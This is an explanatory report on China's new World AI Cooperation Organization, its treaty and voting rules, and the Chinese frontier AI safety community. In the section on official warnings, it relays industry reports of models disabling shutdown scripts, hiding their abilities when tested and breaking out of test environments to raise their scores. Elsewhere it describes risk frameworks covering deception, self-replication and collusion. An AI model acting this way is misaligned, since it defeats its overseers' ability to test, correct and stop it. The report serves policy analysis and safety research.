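# The World AI Cooperation Organization and frontier AI safety in China

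## What the organization is and what its founding agreement says about risk

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later. Members are to cooperate on access to artificial intelligence, common rules and technical standards, and AI risks. The term "AI risks" is hard to define because it can mean anything from a biased hiring tool to the end of human control over machines. An organization could therefore work on AI risks without ever addressing loss of control.

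Frontier AI means the most capable models of the day and the systems that developers build on them. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very widespread harm that is hard to reverse. Examples include a model helping someone with modest training to make a biological weapon, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's intentions and they can no longer correct or stop it. Capacity building means providing training, equipment and advice to help poorer countries develop, use and govern AI. This is more familiar work for international organizations than addressing catastrophic risk. The two can overlap, since a regulator might learn how to test an imported model, but most capacity building need not involve catastrophic risk.

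WAICO, which has member states and a treaty, is also easy to confuse with WAIC, the World AI Conference, a yearly meeting in Shanghai that combines speeches, forums and a technology exhibition. The 2026 conference ran from 17 to 20 July and drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). The city government counted the signing of the WAICO agreement among the conference's results, although it took place the day before the conference opened.

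### From proposal to 38 founding members

Chinese Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal on 26 July 2025 at the opening of WAIC, where China also released a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. Li named Shanghai as the likely seat. On 1 November 2025, President Xi Jinping took the idea to the leaders' meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Gyeongju, South Korea. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes this as the first time China's top leader had put the plan to a multilateral summit. Xi hoped that members would cooperate on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards. That phrase appears almost unchanged in the treaty, in the function with the most room for safety work.

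Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China on 16 July 2026, and the other signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, but Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent body outside the UN system.

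Eight more countries signed at the end of the month, bringing the total to 37. The ministry recorded in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) that Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July. SESEC, a European project that follows standardization in China, lists all 37 in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The list has 16 countries in Asia (where SESEC places Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe, but no Western power.

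Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun put the official count at 38 countries on 9 November, according to the Xinhua report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026). The report does not identify the 38th country.

### What the members agreed to do

The description of the articles here relies on a published article-by-article commentary on the agreement by Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece. Where he paraphrases, the treaty's own wording may be narrower or broader.

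Article 2 lists four purposes for WAICO. The first is to develop and apply AI with people at the centre and for everyone's use. The second is to widen international cooperation and create an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI's development. The third is to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and countries that lack it, by making the technology and its services easier to obtain. The fourth is to "collectively address AI risks, challenges and impacts" while promoting AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy.

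Risk appears only in the fourth purpose, in very broad terms. Loss of control is an AI risk on any reading, so a member that wanted to raise it in Shanghai could cite this clause. But so could a member worried about job losses or fake videos, and the clause does not rank these risks. The adjectives do not clarify the priority either, because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safe" and "secure", and Chinese officials apply it to everything from reliable software to political stability.

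Some short summaries of the agreement omit the half of the clause about risk. RCC, a communications body for post-Soviet states, lists three objectives in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): cooperation, access, and the promotion of safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. The Russian news agency Sputnik lists the same three in *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). The omission may just be for brevity, but promoting trustworthy products is a different task from jointly confronting dangers.

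Article 3 turns the purposes into functions. As Magliveras sets them out, WAICO is to:

- (a) run a platform that matches supply with demand among member states;
- (b) strengthen international cooperation on capacity building;
- (c) align and coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, build consensus on policy, promote interoperability and share best practices;
- (d) strengthen cooperation in AI science and technology, and encourage joint work on an open-source ecosystem;
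- (e) promote global AI governance, and its convergence with the process under way at the UN;
- (f) cooperate with other international organizations.

Function (c) has the most room for work on frontier safety. A shared method for checking whether a model gives useful help with biological weapons could count as a technical standard. A common definition of a serious AI incident, with a duty to report one, could count as a governance rule. Members could also share, as best practice, the capability thresholds that some developers use, which are levels of ability at which a company commits to add safeguards or stop. Function (d) could pay for joint research on keeping AI systems under control, though its other half may work against safety, because nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once a developer has released them for anyone to download. This matters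 much more for a dangerous model than for a harmless one. Functions (e) and (f) would let WAICO pass on findings and take part in work that others lead.

These are only readings that the agreement's wording could support. None of the six functions mentions model testing, incident reporting, thresholds or loss of control. Nor does Magliveras describe any duty on a member to examine a model before release, tell other members about an accident, or let outsiders into a laboratory. Founding treaties are often general, so these omissions are weak evidence about what members will eventually choose to do. They are much better evidence about members' current obligations to one another, under which a government could keep WAICO out of frontier safety without breaking a commitment.

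Article 3 also limits WAICO to the civilian domain, so the organization covers only some catastrophic risks. The limit plainly excludes autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command, but leaves in scope a commercial chatbot that helps a terrorist or a company's agent that escapes its operators. The commentary mentions no rule for a model that a company sells to the public and an army also uses.

Magliveras sees more potential in WAICO than its list of functions might suggest. He argues that the UN's own efforts, including the Global Dialogue on AI Governance that held its first session in July 2026, cannot produce binding law on AI, and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. WAICO might fill this gap with binding principles and guidelines, which would need no new treaty, and the UN would then find it hard to exclude WAICO from its deliberations. He acknowledges that whether WAICO will produce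 such rules is a large "if". He cites no article that empowers its Council to bind members on how they regulate AI. Without that power, any standard on frontier models would depend on governments choosing to adopt it at home.

### Who decides, and by how many votes

The agreement creates a Council of member states, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council elects a chairperson at an annual plenary session, taking fair geographical spread into account. The chair's powers are still to be settled, presumably in rules of procedure. The Council may also set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. This is the most obvious way for safety work to enter, since the Council could create a working group on frontier models without changing the treaty.

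Article 10 opens membership to every state, subject to the Council's approval, and sets no criteria. According to SESEC, the Council may grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organizations. Companies, laboratories and research institutes are neither, so the people who test models seem more likely to take part through a working group.

Article 7 governs voting. The Council can make decisions only when two thirds of all members are present. Members must first seek consensus and may vote only after exhausting every effort to reach it. A proposal then needs the support of two thirds of those present and voting. With 38 members, the quorum is 26. If exactly 26 attend and all of them vote, 18 votes are enough to pass a proposal.

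Magliveras gets lower figures for two other cases. He writes that 13 votes would be enough with 29 members, and that a single vote could carry a decision with three. Neither follows if everyone present votes, because 13 out of a quorum of 20 is 65 percent, just short of two thirds, and one out of two is half. He seems to have rounded down where the rule requires rounding up.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if every member votes | Figure in Magliveras |
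| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 13 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | none |

Abstentions can produce his numbers, because international bodies usually leave abstainers out of the count of members "present and voting". If one of 20 members abstains, 19 are voting and 13 votes are enough. If one of two abstains, the other decides alone. Whether WAICO will count this way is also left to its rules of procedure.

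The voting thresholds are fairly favorable to a safety proposal. At a thinly attended session, 18 of the Council's 38 members could adopt a testing standard, and opponents would need nine votes to block it. If all 38 members voted, they would need 13. The commentary mentions no veto for any member, including China. A reluctant government has more leverage at the consensus stage than it does through its single vote, because someone has to judge when members have exhausted "every effort", and one determined objector can delay that judgment.

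Article 9 requires members to pay annual contributions, on a scale based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The Union has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. WAICO may accept funds from governments, international organizations, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organization's purposes. It may also earn revenue from cooperative projects, which Magliveras takes to mean paid services. The treaty would therefore allow an AI company to help fund WAICO, and perhaps allow WAICO to sell safety evaluations. Magliveras gives no budget figure, though frontier testing requires expensive computing power and scarce specialists.

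### Ratification and the state of the organization

A state normally has to ratify a treaty of this kind, as well as sign it, before it is bound. Under Article 15, the agreement enters into force once three states have ratified it. The 38 "founding members" in the official count are strictly signatories, and the voting figures for 38 members apply only once all of them have ratified.

The Standing Committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, approved ratification on 6 November 2026. Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) reproduces the one-sentence decision. Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, then signed a decree accepting the agreement, and the government published the decree on 18 November, Kazakov (2026) reported in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. In treaty law, acceptance has the same legal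 effect as ratification. Under the decree, Russia's Foreign Ministry is to notify the Chinese government. Once it does, Russia's acceptance should count as the second of the three.

The low threshold matters because it could let a few states make the organization's early decisions. Magliveras worries that an organization with three members would amount to a bilateral arrangement. The corrected arithmetic weakens this concern but doesn't remove it, since any two of the three could form a quorum and, if they agreed, make decisions without the third. The Council's early business includes the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of contributions, so a handful of members may have written all of these before other states ratify. A member that dislikes the result can leave under Article 17 with at least one year's written notice.

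The signatories have met once as a group since the signing. On 17 July 2026 the Foreign Ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, invited them to a meeting in Shanghai on AI governance, industrial cooperation, and the building and running of WAICO. China offered proposals and the other governments said what they hoped for, according to the notice reposted in Sina's *世界人工智能合作组织(WAICO)推进会成功召开* (2026). The notice does not call the meeting a Council session, and it almost certainly was not one, because no signatory had yet ratified the agreement. After the July signatures, SESEC still described WAICO as finalizing its leadership and governance. On 9 November Guo said China would press on with the preparations and work to bring the organization into operation. The report by Cao and Sun mentions no head, no staff and no date for a first Council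 session.

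## Who works on frontier AI safety in China, and whether they have a role in the organization

WAICO has no known staff yet, so any early work it did on frontier models would depend on people who already do that work elsewhere. In China, many of them belong to a small circle in which the same scientists lead the national safety network, speak at WAIC and sign joint statements with Western colleagues. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, publishes detailed reports on this activity in English, but it also takes part in much of it.

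### CnAISDA, a national network without a laboratory

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries have set up since 2023. Its founders launched it in February 2025 during the AI Action Summit in Paris. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), names eight of the founding institutions:

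- two universities, Tsinghua and Peking;
- two research bodies under the industry ministry, the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT);
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences, through its Institute of Automation;
- three other research institutes: the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (Shanghai AI Lab).

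The most thorough outside study of the network is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Based on dozens of interviews, it concluded that CnAISDA existed mainly to represent China abroad and to advise the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, CnAISDA did not test models itself, though some of its members did, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab. Their tests ranged from whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals to whether it produced text that China considers harmful to its image. Singer and colleagues could not always judge the quality of these tests.

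They also doubted that CnAISDA had much influence in China. They thought the government probably backed it mostly to gain a place in international discussions, and that the network had not yet turned this into domestic policy, least of all into rigorous testing of Chinese models. The one sign of influence they saw was a speech by Xi, which suggested that the group's thinking might be reaching the leadership. They proposed WAIC in July 2025 as an early test of whether concrete commitments would follow.

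CnAISDA organized a three-hour session on development and safety, the first time that one of WAIC's main forums had dealt explicitly with AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Huo Fupeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, said there that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government", which no official had publicly confirmed before. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

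The session also produced a revised set of voluntary company commitments. Five were unchanged from December 2024 and covered safety teams, testing, data security, infrastructure security and transparency about models. The sixth, on frontier safety research, was expanded to include preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing abuse in high-risk settings. It did not define those risks, and it no longer mentioned AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) or robots. A new seventh commitment was to take part in international dialogue on safety. Five more companies signed, including the phone maker Honor and the telecoms firm ZTE, bringing the total to 22. CAICT published 43 common practices for carrying out the commitments, but Concordia AI found them too generic to show what any one company did.

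A year later CnAISDA was doing similar work on more technical subjects. On 18 July 2026, two days after the signing of the WAICO agreement, it held a closed-door meeting at WAIC on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including embassy officials and delegation members from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, named three main risks: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of people's own thinking. Other speakers presented safety benchmarks and a scale for rating how mature a developer's safety work is. The participants also discussed how countries could recognize one another's safety standards, which would fit WAICO's function of coordinating technical standards, although Britain, the Netherlands and the United States have not joined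 WAICO.

### Shanghai AI Lab and its red lines

Shanghai AI Lab is a state-backed laboratory that builds models and publishes research on their dangers. Its director, Zhou Bowen, proposed at WAIC in 2024 that safety should improve in proportion to capability. He called this the "45-degree law", after the line on a graph where the two rise equally. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI turned the idea into a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guideline for companies that develop general-purpose models.

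The framework covers seven areas of severe risk:

- cyberattacks;
- biological and chemical weapons;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- AI research that AI systems carry out without human control;
- strategic deception and scheming, in which a model misleads people in pursuit of its own aims;
- self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines;
- collusion between AI systems.

Each area has two thresholds. A red line marks a danger the framework treats as intolerable, and a yellow line below it serves as an early warning. A model below both lines is in the green zone, where its developer can release it normally and keep monitoring it. A model past the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. Nobody enforces this, so it depends on the developer's willingness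 to stop.

A technical report released with the framework applied these thresholds to 18 leading models. The researchers considered where someone would deploy a model, who or what might cause harm with it, and which abilities would make the harm possible, then tested for those abilities. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and some reasoning models were in the yellow zone for deception or self-replication. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most models had passed the yellow line.

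These results are a starting point from 2025 and a poor guide to the models of late 2026, which can do far more. The uncertainty matters most in biology, because a model that can help someone make a weapon can cause a catastrophe without having any intentions of its own. The laboratory was also working on ways to reduce the risk of loss of control. One project aimed to verify mathematically the code that AI agents write, and another trained a reasoning model to reflect on the safety of its own answers. Concordia AI reported both projects alongside the framework as part of SafeWork, the laboratory's wider set of safety tools.

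### Concordia AI's risk monitoring

Concordia AI also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models from several countries over time. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. For each, it calculates a risk index by combining a score for what a model can do with a score for how well its safeguards work. A very capable model that reliably refuses dangerous requests can therefore have a lower index than a weaker model with poor safeguards.

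*10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which covers an earlier edition, reported that the highest index reached by any model had risen over a year by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. These figures describe the riskiest models, and the typical model may have changed much less. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas. The Chinese families DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell, at least on cyberattacks.

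The later results are more worrying for loss of control. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC on 19 July, and in August it reported in the newsletter that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The severalfold rise is hard to compare with the earlier percentages because version 2.0 may measure risk differently.

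Some Chinese developers have begun to let outsiders test their models. On 26 November 2026 the organization published Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek had commissioned. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a payment that did not depend on the outcome. These are good terms for an evaluation that the tested company pays for, but the evaluation was voluntary, and a developer that expected bad results could choose not to commission one.

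Concordia AI has also worked on international crisis planning. At WAIC 2025, it hosted a workshop with Carnegie and research groups at Oxford and Tsinghua on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. An intergovernmental body could take up this work, since a warning about a dangerous model is of little use if governments have no agreed way to pass it on.

### The International Dialogues and the Shanghai Consensus

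The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading Chinese and Western scientists. Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua started them in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The Shanghai meeting ran from 22 to 25 July 2025, ending the day before Li Qiang proposed WAICO. Two CnAISDA members, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Lab, hosted it with the Safe AI Forum, according to *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

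The participants issued a statement, the Shanghai Consensus, which warns of growing evidence that future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control". Earlier IDAIS statements had placed such risks mostly in the future. This one added that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. The scientists made three demands:

- developers of frontier AI should give assurance that their systems are safe;
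- the international community should commit to red lines on AI behaviour that others can verify;
- governments and others should invest in research on AI that is safe by design.

The signatories included Yao, Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton; Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister; Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's cabinet; Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun; Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive; and researchers from Shanghai AI Lab.

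Concordia AI's summary of the three demands mentions no new organization. The scientists may well have had one in mind, because global red lines need someone to verify them, and in Venice in September 2024 the group had already asked for an international body. That earlier statement, carried in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, describes the body as a first mechanism for coordination and says states would later have to go further. Developers would have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross red lines such as replicating, improving themselves or seeking power without human control. Experts and national safety authorities would set up incident reporting and contingency plans.

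The Venice proposal is much more specific about catastrophic risk than WAICO's founding agreement. WAICO's Council could probably adopt parts of it, such as a common format for reporting incidents. But the proposal depends on national authorities that can examine a developer's evidence, and the WAICO agreement does not require members to have such authorities.

IDAIS has met once more since Shanghai. Its fifth dialogue, held in London in 2026, produced a declaration on the potential loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026).

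### Official warnings in 2026

Chinese officials began to use similar language more openly in 2026. In his speech at WAIC on 17 July, Xi called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as translated in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University, identifies this as Xi's first known public mention of AI loss of control, but raises doubts about what the phrase means. It can describe a superhuman system that nobody can stop, or an office agent that deletes the wrong files.

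TC260, a standards committee, published version 3.0 of the national AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Version 2.0 had already expanded the framework's treatment of catastrophic risks and open-source models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 says that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and asks whether its development will exceed what humans can predict and control. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Party's Politburo on AI, used almost the same words at WAIC in 2025. The concern had moved from a scientist's speech into an official document, though this doesn't prove that Zheng influenced the text.

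In the framework, the committee also cites industry reports that some models disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, some hid their abilities when they detected a test, and others broke out of test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. The committee calls for research into common guidelines on catastrophic risk. It also makes innovation the "first priority", and its list of safety risks includes foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips. The framework is guidance and does not bind companies, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), expects regulators to use it as a yardstick.

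Other official warnings came before and after the framework. Concordia AI's newsletter reported on 10 September that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks. In November, "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

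There is evidence that these warnings have not yet changed priorities much. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* described a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of loss of control but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. That ranking predates Xi's speech and may be out of date. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), which came after the speech, found that Chinese laboratories tended to treat safety as a matter of compliance and that regulators concentrated on content. It expected proposals on loss of control to make little progress.

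### Whether any of these bodies has a formal role in WAICO

None of the documents described here gives CnAISDA, Shanghai AI Lab, Concordia AI or IDAIS a formal role in WAICO, meaning a task or seat assigned by a treaty article, a Council decision or a signed agreement. Magliveras's commentary on the founding agreement does not mention any of them, nor does the state news agency Xinhua's report on the founding, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Participants at the CnAISDA meeting on 18 July discussed international cooperation on safety standards, but Tsinghua's account of the meeting does not mention WAICO.

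The closest connection is in TC260's national framework, which names WAICO as an authoritative and open platform that China should use for international cooperation on AI safety governance. The framework also covers deception, loss of control and catastrophic risk, so at least one official Chinese body sees WAICO as a place to discuss safety. But the passage repeats the general wording of the founding agreement and does not make any Chinese institution responsible for this cooperation. Because the framework is Chinese guidance, it also cannot assign work to WAICO or commit the other members to anything.

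Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* forecast that WAICO, which it called WAIO, would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That has not happened so far. CnAISDA was still meeting foreign experts in July 2026, and according to Tsinghua, it represents China in exchanges with safety institutions abroad. WAICO could not easily represent China in this way, because it has to represent all its members.

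China's safety researchers have informal connections to WAICO. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission confirmed the government's support for CnAISDA, and the commission co-hosted the July 2026 meeting of WAICO's signatories. Shanghai AI Lab is in the same city as WAICO's headquarters, and WAIC has hosted both CnAISDA's events and WAICO's launch. These connections would make it easy for officials to involve the researchers, but they don't entitle the researchers to take part or oblige WAICO to listen to them.

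The lack of a formal role is also partly a matter of timing, since WAICO's Council is not known to have met.

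## The view that the organization can carry safety cooperation

The case for using WAICO to work on frontier safety is about what it could do. It rests on four claims:

- the founding agreement gives members a mandate to address AI risks together;
- China has already proposed concrete safety measures that WAICO could take up;
- many countries cannot test or oversee advanced models on their own;
- a permanent body can provide training, shared test methods and emergency contacts all year round.

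The organization has a mandate, but it is very broad, so the case that it can carry safety cooperation depends mostly on what China has proposed, what members need, and what a permanent body could add.

### The Action Plan's safety measures and what carried over

WAIC documents mentioned safety before anyone proposed WAICO. The 2024 conference's Shanghai Declaration listed "maintaining AI safety" among its aims, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026). The July 2025 Action Plan was much more specific.

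Several of the plan's measures would help governments that have no testing laboratory. Mutual recognition of test results would let one country rely on another's test instead of repeating it. Through a framework for sharing threat information, every member could learn of a newly discovered way to get weapons advice out of a model. The plan also called for more research on interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings and might one day show whether a model is deceiving its users. Traceability systems would help investigators find out who had misused a model.

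The table sets the plan's safety provisions, as Concordia AI summarized them, beside the treaty functions that Magliveras describes.

| Action Plan, 2025 | Closest function in the agreement, 2026 | What carried over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment, targeted mitigation and emergency response | (c) governance rules | A general basis for common rules, but no assessments or emergency procedures |
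| Shared testing platforms with mutually recognized results | (c) technical standards and interoperability | Common standards, but no testing or recognition of results |
| Global framework for sharing threat information | (c) best practices; (f) work with other organizations | Exchange of good practice, but no threat reports |
| More research on interpretability, transparency and safety | (d) science and technology cooperation | Joint research, but not specifically on safety |
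| Traceability to prevent misuse | (c) governance rules | Nothing specific |
| Compliance system and safety guidelines for open-source communities | (d) open-source ecosystem | Support for open source, but no safety guidelines |
| International exchange of best practices on AI safety | (c) best practices | Most of it, but not limited to safety |

The agreement kept the plan's forms of cooperation but dropped most of the safety content. RCC lists WAICO's main functions as technical standards, interoperability and an open-source ecosystem, which is consistent with this. The change matters most for open source. The plan combined support for open models with safety guidelines, but the agreement's open-source function includes only the support.

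This doesn't show that China has abandoned the measures. Nearly every row of the table lists a function that WAICO's Council could use to take them up. On 17 July 2026, the day after the signing, the chair's statement from WAIC called for technical monitoring, early warning, emergency response and international mechanisms for managing crises. Emergency response was therefore still on China's agenda, though the statement does not bind WAICO's members.

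### What China has done since the plan

When the Action Plan came out, Concordia AI read it as strongly supporting joint testing and emergency protocols, but doubted its practical effect. The organizers had issued it under the conference's name, not the central government's, and nobody had publicly named a government body or a mechanism to carry it out. WAICO could partly address this objection, since it will have a Council, a Secretariat and contributions from members. But none of its six functions is to carry out the Action Plan, so the members would have to choose to take that on.

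Chinese institutions have meanwhile pursued parts of the plan through other channels. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), by Yao Xu of Fudan University (not the computer scientist Andrew Yao), reviews the year after the plan's release. A China-ASEAN AI Safety Network comes close to the plan's safety provisions. It would cover safety assessment, early warning about model risks, deepfake detection and emergency coordination. Ministers from China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have agreed to promote its launch. China and African countries have also agreed to work together against the misuse of AI.

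Work on access to AI has gone much further. By February 2026 Alibaba had openly released more than 400 Qwen models, and developers had made more than 200,000 other models from them. A team in Uganda used Qwen 3 to build Sunflower, which covers 31 Ugandan languages. Malaysia's NurAI, also based on Chinese open models, gives advice on complying with Islamic law. In October 2025 a workshop in Shanghai trained 38 people from 21 countries. The subjects Yao lists include governance, ethics and industrial uses of AI, but not safety testing.

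Yao argues that developing countries are more likely to suffer from unsafe AI because they lack the technical skills and resources to govern it. The review proposes helping them assess AI systems through training, shared tools and joint research, and notifying them promptly of threats. This is probably the most practical route to safety work at WAICO, because members already want training and could add testing to it without a new treaty. However, the work would at first have little to do with catastrophic risk. One of Yao's examples is a tool for detecting election disinformation, and an official who can use it still can't tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

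Yao looks mainly to the UN to address the most severe risks. The review calls for red lines against "unacceptable risks", including failures of highly autonomous systems, and for member states to negotiate safety principles within the UN. It describes WAICO as a cooperation platform for the Global South and puts development at the centre of AI governance.

### How many countries lack the means

The best evidence of need comes from *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November study by the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the study with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge.

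The researchers checked public records from 24 countries against 130 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the law requires anyone to report AI incidents. A "no" meant only that they had found no public evidence. They used the answers to grade each country from S (the best) to D on 22 broader measures, but did not combine the grades into a national score. A grade of S or A meant a country had "relatively stable arrangements". The cutoff for laws and institutions was 31 August 2026.

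| Measure | Countries with relatively stable arrangements, out of 24 |
| --- | --- |
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Spotting and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 |
| Cross-border notification and joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | 6 |
| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | 5 |

Incident reporting was one of the measures for which fewer than 30 percent of the countries had stable arrangements. Fewer than 40 percent had them for adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Most governments could write a standard and monitor for problems, but far fewer could test a system, restrict its use or tell a neighbouring country that something had gone wrong.

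The sample differs greatly from WAICO's membership. Thirteen of its 24 countries are high-income, including the United States and Britain, which have not joined WAICO. China, Indonesia and Vietnam are in both groups, but Laos, Togo and Dominica are only in WAICO. The researchers warn against applying the results to other countries. Even so, richer countries were better prepared overall, and only six countries in this fairly rich sample had stable incident reporting, so it would be surprising if WAICO's poorest members did better.

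The World Internet Conference makes five proposals for coordination:

- **Evaluation:** compare test methods and run joint tests, then gradually explore whether countries can accept one another's results.
- **Verification:** check companies' safety commitments through their records, their models' behaviour and, eventually, technical means such as evidence from hardware.
- **Incidents:** agree on a common reporting format, contact points, response deadlines and joint exercises.
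- **Agents and open models:** set limits on what agents may do, release open models in phases according to their risks, and keep records of later use.
- **Capacity building:** provide cheap tools in local languages, regional training and long-term technical support.

The study's survey of existing multilateral mechanisms includes WAICO, alongside the UN's scientific panel on AI and an international network of AI testing bodies. Its chapter of proposals omits WAICO and names the UN, WAIC and the World Internet Conference itself as places for cooperation. The researchers may have thought WAICO too new to assign work to. The tasks they suggest for international organizations, such as aligning standards and supporting joint exercises, would fit WAICO's functions.

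An organization that followed this agenda would spend only part of its time on catastrophic risk. The study ranks misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns. It describes catastrophic risks as poorly understood, but recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and keeping the ability to shut systems down. It also suggests biosecurity as one of the starting points and calls for international research on loss of control over superintelligence.

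### What a permanent body could add

Incident contacts are probably the easiest service for WAICO to offer. Each member would name an official to receive warnings, and the members would agree on what counts as serious. China has a possible template in the guidelines that TC260, the standards committee, issued in September 2025. They divide AI incidents into four levels of severity and have companies notify regulators of significant ones, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reported. The guidelines cover harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks, but not loss of control. Concordia AI thought the same procedures could later be used for frontier risks, and that emergency response could become an area of international coordination.

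Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organization, fears that WAICO will help to spread state control of information. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), he argues that institutions gradually shape what people accept as best practice by training officials, setting standards and coordinating research. His argument also supports the safety case, because safety testing could spread the same way if WAICO taught it.

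Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asia, writes that WAICO could make AI safer as Chinese models spread abroad if it encouraged stricter testing. She notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than comparable Western ones. But she also doubts that WAICO will add much to China's existing projects with other countries.

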